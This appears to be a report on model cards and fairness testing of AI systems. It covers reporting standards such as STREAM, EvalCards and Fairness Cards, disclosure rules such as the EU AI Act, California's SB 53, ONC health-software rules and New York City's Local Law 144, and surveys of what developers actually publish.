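Jigsaw is closing Perspective API. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, cites lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no help with moving to another one. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat a test that used the API or score a new model on the same scale as an old one. A developer who uses an outside scoring service can partly protect against this by saving the model's raw outputs, so that a later tool can score both old and new models.

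### When the model writes text

In a test of a hiring model, the groups are made up of applicants. With a model that writes text, "results for Muslim women" could mean what the model writes about Muslim women or how well it answers their questions. "Group" can also mean the language of the conversation. Each meaning needs a different test. To check what the model writes about people, a tester can change the description of a person in a prompt and compare the outputs. To find out whether some people get worse answers, the tester has to collect questions from different kinds of people. To compare languages, the tester needs fluent speakers to judge the output. A model might write equally warm references for men and women and still give poor advice to people with limited English.

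Developers are often vague about which languages they tested. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) examined the public documentation of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base in *EvalCards*. The release announcement mentioned 119 languages in training but did not make clear which ones Alibaba had tested. The researchers looked up each test the announcement cited and counted 63 tested languages.

Results also depend on how the tester asks. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, show this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another of Alibaba's open-weight models. They asked it to write about four kinds of people (Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women) in four jobs (chief executive, nurse, engineer and teacher). They used four types of request, each in five wordings, for a total of 320 prompts. They ran every prompt five times at each of two randomness settings, which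 produced 3,200 outputs, and counted how many contained at least one of 12 words they associated with stereotypes, such as "submissive", "aggressive" and "traditional".

| Share of outputs with a listed word (%) | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Tell a story | 21.0 | 23.0 | 18.5 | 13.5 |
| Explain an incident at work | 4.0 | 13.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
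| Write a personnel memo | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

An auditor who flags any group with a rate above 5% would flag all four groups if the prompts asked only for stories, but none if they asked only for personnel memos. Christian men have the highest rate in job descriptions, while Muslim men have the highest rate in the other rows. When the researchers reran a smaller, fixed set of prompts and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, the highest rate for any group still varied between 9.4% and 12.5%.

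These numbers are better evidence that results depend on the prompt than that the model stereotypes anyone. Stories are longer than memos and describe people more, so listed words like "quiet" and "emotional" will turn up in harmless ones. A single 5% limit for both kinds of text makes little sense. The gap between groups within each row is more informative, and in stories it is 9.5 points. Each figure comes from 200 outputs, but these are repeated answers to only 20 prompts, so the uncertainty is greater than it would be with 200 separate prompts.

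Vladimirova and colleagues ran a smaller test on a model from the French company Mistral. They told it that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked it to guess which was which. They added that Elena liked birdwatching and Philippe did not like travelling. At the less random setting, the model chose Elena as the manager in 50% of answers and Philippe in 26%. At the more random setting, it chose Philippe in 28% and Elena in 26%. In the remaining answers it did not clearly choose either. A tester who used only one setting could have reported either a clear lean towards Elena or no clear lean, depending on the setting.

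Leaving out refusals can also make a result misleading. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 requests for a story about a Muslim family and 2 of 100 about a Christian one, and the stories it writes are all fine. If the tester drops the refusals as missing data, both groups get a perfect score. Vladimirova and colleagues cite research that found differences in refusal rates by gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. In their own tests, Qwen2.5 almost never refused, so refusals did not affect the results.

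They propose that developers publish a Fairness Card with any generative model they release or claim to have made fairer. Besides the items in the checklist above, the card gives the exact prompts and rewordings, the randomness settings, the number of samples, how refusals are treated and how responses are scored. It reports the worst result for any group as well as averages, and covers at least the groups defined by pairs of the main attributes. For a commercial product, it must also describe the standing instructions and safety filters around the model, since users interact with the whole system.

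The paper includes two completed cards, one for the Qwen2.5 study and one for an imaginary chatbot. The chatbot's card, dated May 2026, reports toxicity scores from Perspective API. Seven months later, nobody will be able to repeat that part of the test, even though the card names the service and the cut-off score.

### Testing with names on CVs

Researchers often test language models on race and gender together by changing the name on a CV. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) takes 6,006 real job postings and creates four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair have the same education, work history, age and gender, but one has a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. To cover gender too, the study extends each pair to four versions, with names that suggest a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Any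 consistent difference in the ratings must come from the names.

Results from a test that uses first names may not describe how the model treats real Black women, because a model could give names no weight and still score applicants from certain neighbourhoods lower. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names to represent eight combinations of race and gender, and it treats these labels as signals that a name sends, not as facts about anyone. A model card should describe its labels in the same way and list the names.

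The comparison also needs a baseline. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with identical ones that had no name. A fast version of Gemini gave an underqualified CV a lower score when it had a name. This held for both men's and women's names and for all three racial groups in the study. A fast version of Claude gave two well-qualified CVs higher scores when they had names from any of the three groups. A test that compared only the groups with each other could have missed both effects. One version of ChatGPT raised the underqualified CV's score only when the name suggested a Black applicant. Newer models have replaced these, but the differences show that a result reported in a card for one model and one CV may not hold for others.

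### Three newer reporting standards

Several groups have tried to turn such lessons into standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Dhar and colleagues designed EvalCards for all kinds of general-purpose models. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) describe records that a program assembles from results that are already public.

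| | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Checklist of 28 criteria and a three-page template | Short table | Website covering 5,816 models |
| Who supplies the information | Developer or outside tester | Developer | Mostly existing databases |
| Main demands | An example question, how the testers got the best out of the model, a human comparison, and what result would have changed the conclusion | Languages tested, a measure and prompting method for each score, outside risk assessments, and a way to dispute claims | Settings needed to repeat a test, and who reported each score |
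| Results by group of people | Not required | Not required, apart from languages | Only where a test already has such categories |

These formats suit language models better than the 2019 model card does, but as the last row shows, a developer who replaced the card with STREAM or EvalCards could satisfy either one without revealing whether the model works worse for women. Fairness Cards fill that gap. NIST has also drafted guidance, AI 800-2, on automated tests of language models, and took public comments on it until March 31, 2026.

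STREAM is the strictest of the three. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. McCaslin and colleagues tried to make superficial answers difficult by asking specific questions. For instance, they ask whether anyone independent checked the answer key, rather than how the developer built the test. However, STREAM scores only the reporting, so a thorough account of a useless test can get full marks.

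Reed and colleagues applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were only partly met by any report, and 7 were not met at all. None of the reports included an example question. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. The researchers picked these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so other companies probably did worse. The researchers also think reporting has generally become more detailed over time.

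Dhar and colleagues tried to complete an EvalCard for each of three models using public documents. The safety result for OLMo 2, an open model, was a single average over six datasets, so readers couldn't tell whether the model did badly on any one risk. They found no safety results for Qwen3-4B-Base or Gemini Flash 2.0, and they couldn't determine the measure or the prompting method for any of Gemini's 13 scores.

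Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues studied about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the model-test pairings, only one party had reported a score. In about half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% limit. The figure for missing settings may be somewhat too high, because a program that gathers results from databases and leaderboards can miss a setting that a developer mentioned in an appendix. The disagreements between organisations are harder to dismiss, and they are a good reason to include those settings in the card.

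### How much to publish

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to be one or two pages long, but under STREAM, only information in the report itself counts, even if the details are easy to find elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues argue that readers should have all the evidence in one place. They wrote sample answers to their own questions, and many took only a few sentences. The sample entry for the hiring model covers all eleven items in about a page, so length is a poor reason to omit any of them. Length does become a problem when there are hundreds of groups or tests, in which case the developer can put the main results first and the rest in an appendix.

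The Evaluation Cards website deals with length by showing the same record in two ways. The research view lists each missing setting by name. The default view, for officials and other non-specialists, might show only "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented". Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues also accept incomplete records, because long forms have rarely caught on. Accepting them seems sensible as long as the gaps are visible.

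Some details, such as a sample answer to a question about weapons, could help people do harm, and STREAM lets developers black out the dangerous parts. If a developer has to leave out more, it can show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Results by group seldom need to be withheld. Someone who wants to fool a face-recognition camera can put on glasses or wait until dark, but can't change their age. A developer might therefore have reason to withhold the exact lighting in which the camera fails, but hardly ever its error rate for people over 60.

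Publishing test prompts lets anyone train a model to do well on them, but a developer who keeps them secret can pick the ones that make its model look good. Vladimirova and colleagues concede that Fairness Cards do not prevent this kind of selection. They recommend using the same types of prompt for every version and always reporting the worst result. A developer could go further by publishing half the prompts and giving the other half to an outside tester. If the model does much better on the published half, it has probably been trained to do well on those prompts.

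## What laws and buyers require to be disclosed

The sample entry above is voluntary, so a developer who dislikes the result for women over 50 can leave it out. Some laws and buyers limit that choice. Few use the term "model card", but most require some of the same information. They differ in who can read it and who chooses the groups.

| Rule | Who discloses, and to whom | Intended use | Results by group | Status in December 2026 |
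|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer to customers and regulators | Required, with foreseeable misuse | Required in part, but the Act lists no groups | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer to regulators and to companies that build on the model | Required | Not required | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models to the public | Required | Not required | Took effect in January 2026 |
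| US federal purchasing guidance | Vendors of language models to government agencies | Through cards and usage policies | Not required | Issued in December 2025 |
| US certification of health software | Software companies to hospitals and clinics | Required, with out-of-scope uses | A fairness result, with groups left to the developer | Requirement ends on December 28, 2026 |
| FDA guidance on medical devices | Manufacturers to the FDA and to users | Required by device law | Recommended, with examples of groups | Not binding; issued as a draft in January 2025 |
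| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers to the public | Not required | Required for 23 fixed categories | Enforced since July 2023 |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main disclosure rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, lending and school admissions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, shows that the law applies to any company that puts an AI system on the European market, wherever the company is based.

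The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". Evidence of that purpose includes instructions, technical documents, advertisements and sales talk. If the instructions for the German warehouse-hiring model limit it to warehouse jobs but a brochure also recommends it for office jobs, a regulator could treat office jobs as part of the intended purpose. The developer would then need test results for office jobs too.

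"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means a use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It includes honest mistakes. For example, a manager would be misusing a hiring model by using its old scores to decide whom to lay off. If the developer can foresee that such misuse may harm people's rights, the instructions must warn about it.

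The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, in this case the warehouse company. The instructions must include the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for the groups of people it is meant for. The developer must also keep a technical file for regulators, which must always include accuracy for such groups. Applicants have no right to see either document. The Act doesn't say which groups to report or whether to combine attributes, so a developer could compare only men and women.

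European standards bodies are supposed to work out technical details of this kind, but they are late, which is largely why the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) moved the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

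Older systems get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sold even one copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The developer of the warehouse model could therefore sell version 3.2 in 2028 without reporting any results by group. If the developer retrained the model to treat older women better, that might count as a significant change of design, and the full rules would then apply. This gives companies a reason not to make such improvements, though few can leave their software unchanged for long.

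The same regulation makes testing by group easier. European data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, but the new Article 4a lets developers, and organisations that use their systems, process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that artificial or anonymised data would not work. They may not give anyone else access to the sensitive data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

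These safeguards protect people whose ethnicity or health data would otherwise stay in a company's files for years. They also make results harder to check, because a developer who relies on Article 4a apparently can't give the labels to an outside auditor and may no longer have them when it releases the next version. For most systems, the article permits this testing but doesn't require it. Sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so a developer who says that data-protection law prevents all testing by group is overstating the problem.

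Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers must give information to companies that build on their models and, on request, to regulators. A voluntary code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form for this. The form's entry on intended uses lets a developer describe either the uses it has in mind or the uses it restricts. A developer can therefore fill in the entry by copying prohibitions from its usage policy, without naming any task the model does well. The form has an entry for steps taken against bias in the training data but none for results by group. The code only encourages developers to consider making the information public.

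### The largest models: California and the federal government

California's SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach. When such a company releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, it must publish a transparency report on its website. The report must include the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and say how far outsiders took part in those assessments.

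A model card or system card that contains all this counts as a transparency report, so SB 53 in effect makes part of the 2019 proposal mandatory for the biggest developers. It does not require them to report results by group. The closest requirement is the list of supported languages, and a developer can include Tigrinya without having tested the model in it. The law also sets no standard for how specific a statement of intended use must be.

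In a December 2025 memo, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that buy large language models to request at least an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report bad output, and a model, system or data card. The memo carries out an executive order that requires the government to buy models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, but the office advises them not to demand trade secrets such as model weights.

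A vendor can meet the minimum requirement by sending the card it has already published, even if it leaves out information the agency needs. An agency that wants to know how often a chatbot gives people with limited English wrong answers about benefits has to request that result in the contract. Government buyers have more power than most customers to insist on such results, and a result produced for one agency would be useful to others.

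### American health care

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical devices for a stated intended use, and a manufacturer that wants to market a device for a substantially different use needs a new clearance. An intended-use statement therefore has more legal force for a medical device than in an ordinary model card. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on devices that contain AI includes an example model card in an appendix, but the format is optional. The guidance recommends reporting performance by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, and also by hospital and equipment. The "factors" section of the 2019 card similarly covers both people and recording conditions.

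The FDA does not class many of the programs that advise hospital staff as medical devices. For some of these programs, another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has required something very close to a model card. ONC certifies electronic record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a company whose certified product includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alarm, has had to supply 31 items of information about the tool. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that this applies even if another company developed the tool.

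The regulation, printed in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), requires unusually detailed disclosure of intended use. A company must identify the tool's intended patients and users, and state whether the tool should inform a clinician's decision or replace it. The company must also describe the tasks, situations and patients for which it cautions against using the tool.

The regulation lists nine kinds of patient data, including race, language, sex, gender identity and date of birth. A company must disclose which of these its tool uses as inputs and, for those only, how well the training data represent patients. If a sepsis alarm doesn't use race as an input, its developer doesn't have to describe how well the training data represent patients by race, even though the alarm may still miss more cases among Black patients.

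The company must also report the tool's "fairness" on its own test data, but it can choose which measure and groups to use. A company could have met this requirement by reporting the nearly equal false positive rates of the reweighted mortality model from the hospital study, even though that model missed most deaths. For tests on data from elsewhere, the company can mark the information as unavailable.

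Even these requirements are about to end. In late 2025 ONC proposed to remove them as part of a wider deregulation, and the final rule came out on October 28, 2026. It takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. In a letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label and noted that ONC wanted to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule drops only 14, but it still removes the model card requirements.

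ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) says the changes are meant to reduce the burden on developers and encourage competition. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports three arguments against the card: clinicians rarely opened it while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some pointed out that the card's main readers were the hospital teams that choose and oversee software, not doctors at the bedside.

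That reply is persuasive, since a surgeon doesn't read the purchasing file for an operating table either. The nondiscrimination rule is also a poor substitute. It puts the duty on hospitals, which must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, and the card gave them that information.

Hospitals can still get the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 items into purchase agreements and to require them again with every update. They should also ask for the number of patients and positive cases in each group, which the federal rule never required. A large hospital chain can probably insist on such terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the software without them.

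### New York City's hiring law

Unlike these rules, Local Law 144 specifies both the groups and the formula for fairness results but does not require a statement of the tool's intended use. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias.

Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. These requirements apply to the employer even when another company developed the tool.

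Auditors have to use the categories from federal employment reports, which are two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of these. For each category, the auditor calculates a selection rate, the share of candidates whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares this with the most successful category, using a formula that Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* sets out:

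impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

Suppose 5,000 people apply for programming jobs, and that all of them belong to four of the seven racial and ethnic groups.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,500 | 600 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 600 | 228 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Asian men | 1,400 | 532 | 38% | 0.95 |
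| Asian women | 700 | 252 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Hispanic men | 350 | 126 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Hispanic women | 150 | 51 | 34% | 0.85 |
| Black men | 210 | 84 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 90 | 18 | 20% | 0.50 |

The tool selects Black women half as often as white men, but a gap this large appears only in the categories that combine sex and race. The separate tables for sex and race show much smaller gaps. Women's selection rate is 0.92 times that of men, and Black applicants' rate is 0.86 times that of white applicants.

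American employers often compare such ratios with 0.80, because federal guidelines from 1978 treat anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool.

Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score for all candidates and calculates the share of each category that scored above it. This "scoring rate" replaces the selection rate. It works for any scale, but it can differ a lot from the rate at which an employer actually selects candidates. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates, a group could have many people just above the median but hardly anyone in the top 5%, and its ratio would still look acceptable.

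Neither version measures mistakes. A program that picked applicants by tossing a coin would get ratios close to 1, even though it would reject half the suitable candidates in every group. The false rejection rate in the sample entry for the warehouse model is more informative, but it depends on recruiters' judgement of who was suitable. New York's formula needs only the tool's decisions and the candidates' own answers about sex and race, so an auditor can apply it to any employer.

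### How the 2% exclusion works

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratio calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The 90 Black women in the example are 1.8% of the applicants. If the auditor leaves them out, the lowest ratio in any of the three tables is 0.85, and the employer can truthfully say that every ratio in its audit is above 0.80.

Allowing exclusions makes sense because every ratio depends on the highest selection rate in the table, and a tiny category can have that rate by luck. If five Pacific Islander men had also applied and the tool had selected four of them, their 80% rate would have cut the ratio for white men from 1.00 to 0.50.

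The limit is a share of the data, but the reliability of a result depends mostly on the number of people. The tool selected 18 of 90 Black women, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 13% to 29%, well below the 40% for white men. The auditor may leave this result out, even though chance is a poor explanation for the gap. In an audit of 1,000 people, the auditor must include a category of 20. If the tool selected 8 of them, the interval would be 22% to 61%, which is wide enough to fit almost any conclusion. In an audit of 500,000 people, the auditor could leave out a category of 9,999.

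Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* notes that the published summary must still include the number of applicants in an excluded category. The rule also requires the category's selection or scoring rate and the auditor's reason for excluding it. Anyone who finds the line "Black women: 90 applicants, 20% selected" can calculate the missing ratio by dividing 20% by the highest group's rate of 40%. But a journalist or job applicant who scans the column of ratios for low numbers won't see it. The city could solve this by replacing the 2% limit with a minimum number of people, or by requiring every ratio to be published with its confidence interval.

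The summary must also state how many people the auditor could not place in any category, usually because they did not answer the questions about sex or race. This number is worth checking before the ratios. If 3,000 of 5,000 applicants left the form blank, the table covers only the other 2,000, and readers cannot tell whether the 3,000 fared differently.

### Whether employers comply

Few employers seem to have published anything in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates.

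The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for instance when its score outweighs every other criterion. An employer can decide that its recruiters will give the score less weight than that, and it doesn't have to explain the decision. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer with no such tool from one that has a tool and has ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

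The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible cases that the agency had missed. These cases are only "possible" because the auditors, like the students, had difficulty telling which tools the law covers.

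The agency relied mostly on complaints and received few. According to a statement from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often don't know that a program has screened them, particularly when the employer discloses nothing. Applicants who don't know about a tool won't complain that its audit is missing. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

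Employers also have a reason to stay silent. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use is a separate violation, so fines can add up, but only if the city notices. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit that could cost far more. Better inspections would help. So would requiring every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses such a tool, because a false statement is easier to prosecute than a missing one.

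### Who should fix the categories

Local Law 144 is the only rule in this section that sets the categories for reporting results by group. The AI Act, the FDA's guidance and the expiring health-software rule let developers choose the categories, with varying amounts of advice. SB 53, the federal purchasing memo and the EU's form for general-purpose models do not require results by group.

Fixed categories stop a developer from choosing groups after seeing the results. They also let applicants compare employers, and let an inspector check for a missing row without knowing any statistics. But developers who report only the fixed categories all miss the same problems. New York's list has no age bands and no disability category. In the sample entry for the German warehouse model, the false rejection rate was 12% for both women and men, and the problem appeared only among women over 50, so New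 York's categories would have hidden it.

A fixed list also becomes outdated. The categories in New York's rule for Local Law 144 predate the federal revision of 2024, so an Iranian applicant falls under white. They also have no place for non-binary people. A city can update its list, but doing so takes new drafts and hearings. New York's rule went through two of each before the city adopted it.

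Developers who choose which groups to report on can pick the ones relevant to their model. A speech recogniser needs results by accent and a skin-cancer detector needs them by skin tone, and no legislature is likely to foresee every such case. But developers can also leave out a group for which the model does badly, and use the words "when appropriate" as an excuse. Developers of competing products may also report on different groups, so buyers can't compare their fairness results.

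The best rule would probably combine the two approaches. A law could require every developer to report results for a short list of categories and their main combinations. It could also make them name the other attributes relevant to the stated use and explain why they left any of them untested. The 2019 model card proposal already includes this second part, since it lists relevant and evaluated factors separately. The required list would have to stay short because most employers have too few applicants to fill many combinations.

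### Combined grounds in discrimination law

A measured gap for Black women does not necessarily give a Black woman grounds to sue, but American courts have become somewhat more open to such claims since the judge in *DeGraffenreid* refused to consider race and sex together. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court accepted that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women well. Another appeals court took the same view of Asian women in 1994, and in 2020 a third allowed women over 40 to sue for discrimination based on sex and age together.

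The Supreme Court has not settled the question, and some lower courts have let plaintiffs add only one further attribute to sex. In those courts, a claim by disabled Black women over 50 might fail. A California statute that took effect in January 2025 makes clear that the state's own laws prohibit discrimination based on any combination of protected characteristics. Canada's federal human rights law has included a similar provision since 1998.

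Britain's Equality Act 2010 includes a section on combined discrimination, which covers only two characteristics at a time. In 2011 the government announced that it would not bring the section into force, citing the cost to business.

In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that two grounds together cannot amount to discrimination if neither does alone. Parris, a retired lecturer, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. The college's scheme paid one only if the couple had married or formed a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was already over 60, so no gay man of his age could have met the condition. The court found no unlawful discrimination by sexual orientation or by age, and therefore none by the combination. A claim based on a gap that appears only in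 a combined row of a model card could fail for the same reason.

A 2023 EU directive on pay transparency has since recognised discrimination based on sex in combination with another protected ground, such as ethnicity or age. Member states had to put it into national law by June 2026. But the directive does not oblige employers to collect data on any ground except sex. A Black woman in Germany who suspects that a program sets her pay too low can now bring a claim that combines sex and ethnicity, but she will usually have to do so without figures on other Black women.

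## What published cards contain and whether they help

Most developers have no legal duty to report results by group, so their cards reflect what they choose to disclose. Surveys of these cards broadly agree that developers usually describe how they trained a model, less often describe how well it works, and hardly ever give results for groups defined by more than one trait.

### Cards on Hugging Face

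*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey, but it is now mostly of historical interest. It studied the 74,970 models that Hugging Face hosted on October 1, 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but these models accounted for about 90% of downloads. A program searched each card for words that indicate a section on a particular subject.

| Share of cards with the section (%) | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
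|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17.4 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 | 47 |
| Citation | 14.4 | 67 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 | 9 |

The most downloaded models had longer cards, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for all cards, but fewer than half had an evaluation section. Developers who reported results usually gave one figure for the whole test set. Among the 100 most popular models, 89% of limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production", while only about half discussed the limits of the data.

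A more recent survey, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), found much higher figures. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined, more than 90% mentioned evaluation measures, about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, and about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses.

This doesn't show that cards improved between 2022 and 2025. Liang and colleagues counted every card on the platform, including two-line descriptions of hobbyists' experiments. Mamirov and colleagues chose 100 cards to cover different kinds and sizes of model, but explain little about how they chose them. They also counted passing mentions anywhere in a card, and found that many remarks on bias were superficial. With 100 cards, a figure of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points even if the sample is random.

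Bhat and colleagues rated their 132 documents by hand, which makes their figures easier to interpret. Of these documents, 32% mentioned out-of-scope uses and 35% included some discussion of bias or ethics, but fewer than 10% gave a measurement to support that discussion. Company cards generally covered more than those on Hugging Face. Of the 50 Hugging Face cards in the sample, all for popular models, only one discussed bias or ethics.

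None of these surveys counted results for combined groups. The best evidence on those comes from *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, which sorted the contents of 48 Hugging Face cards into the sections of the 2019 proposal. In 44 of the 48, the section for intersectional results was empty. In 27, the developer had not named any factors for the evaluation. The researchers had selected popular models with cards of at least 1,000 words, and took no more than one card from each organisation, so shorter cards are unlikely to do better. (The section for decision thresholds was empty in 45 cards, but many of these models write text or make pictures and have no cut-off to report.)

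Puhlfürß and colleagues found similar results in the ten cards they examined. All ten described the quality of the data, the training or the results, but none explained which factors affect the model's accuracy. Reporting these factors was the new part of the 2019 proposal, and it is the part developers have adopted least.

### What large developers report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with general-purpose models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each one on how much detail it gave about seven subjects. It received a 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 if it mentioned it vaguely, 2 if it gave a concrete result but little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the result.

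Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap is probably real, but the sampling exaggerates it. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so they included a paper on bias because it covered bias. They included a developer's report because the company had released a model, and scored it 0 on any subject it left out.

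Of the seven subjects, the two that matter most here are "bias", which covers stereotypes and harmful associations in a model's output, and "performance disparity", which covers how much better the model works for some groups than for others. Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to report performance disparity.

| Average detail in release reports (0–3) | Bias | Performance disparity |
|---|---|---|
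| Google | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Cohere | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 1.36 |

Most of these companies wrote more about stereotypes than about unequal performance, although a buyer needs to know about both.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on bias has declined, but their quarterly average scores give a more mixed picture when combined by year and weighted by the number of models.

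| Year of release | Models | Bias | Performance disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Reporting on bias became less detailed between 2023 and 2024 and then levelled off. Reporting on performance disparity has given little detail throughout, with no clear trend since 2023. Newer companies that publish little could explain only part of the decline in detail on bias, because some companies also cut back from one model to the next. Meta gave detailed bias results for its first two Llama models but only vague remarks for its latest. Google and Anthropic show similar declines.

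Ten people who work for model developers explained some of the reasons in interviews in September 2025. One said that their company did not treat bias as a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies worry about offensive output because it damages their reputation, whereas unequal performance rarely makes the news. Others mentioned practical obstacles, such as a lack of staff and good tests.

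Ten interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but they are still informative because people have little reason to invent a motive that makes their employer look bad. They also suggest that customers may achieve more by asking for results by group before signing a contract than by complaining afterwards.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than cards. Its researchers score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build, test and distribute their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 41 out of 100 for 13 companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36.

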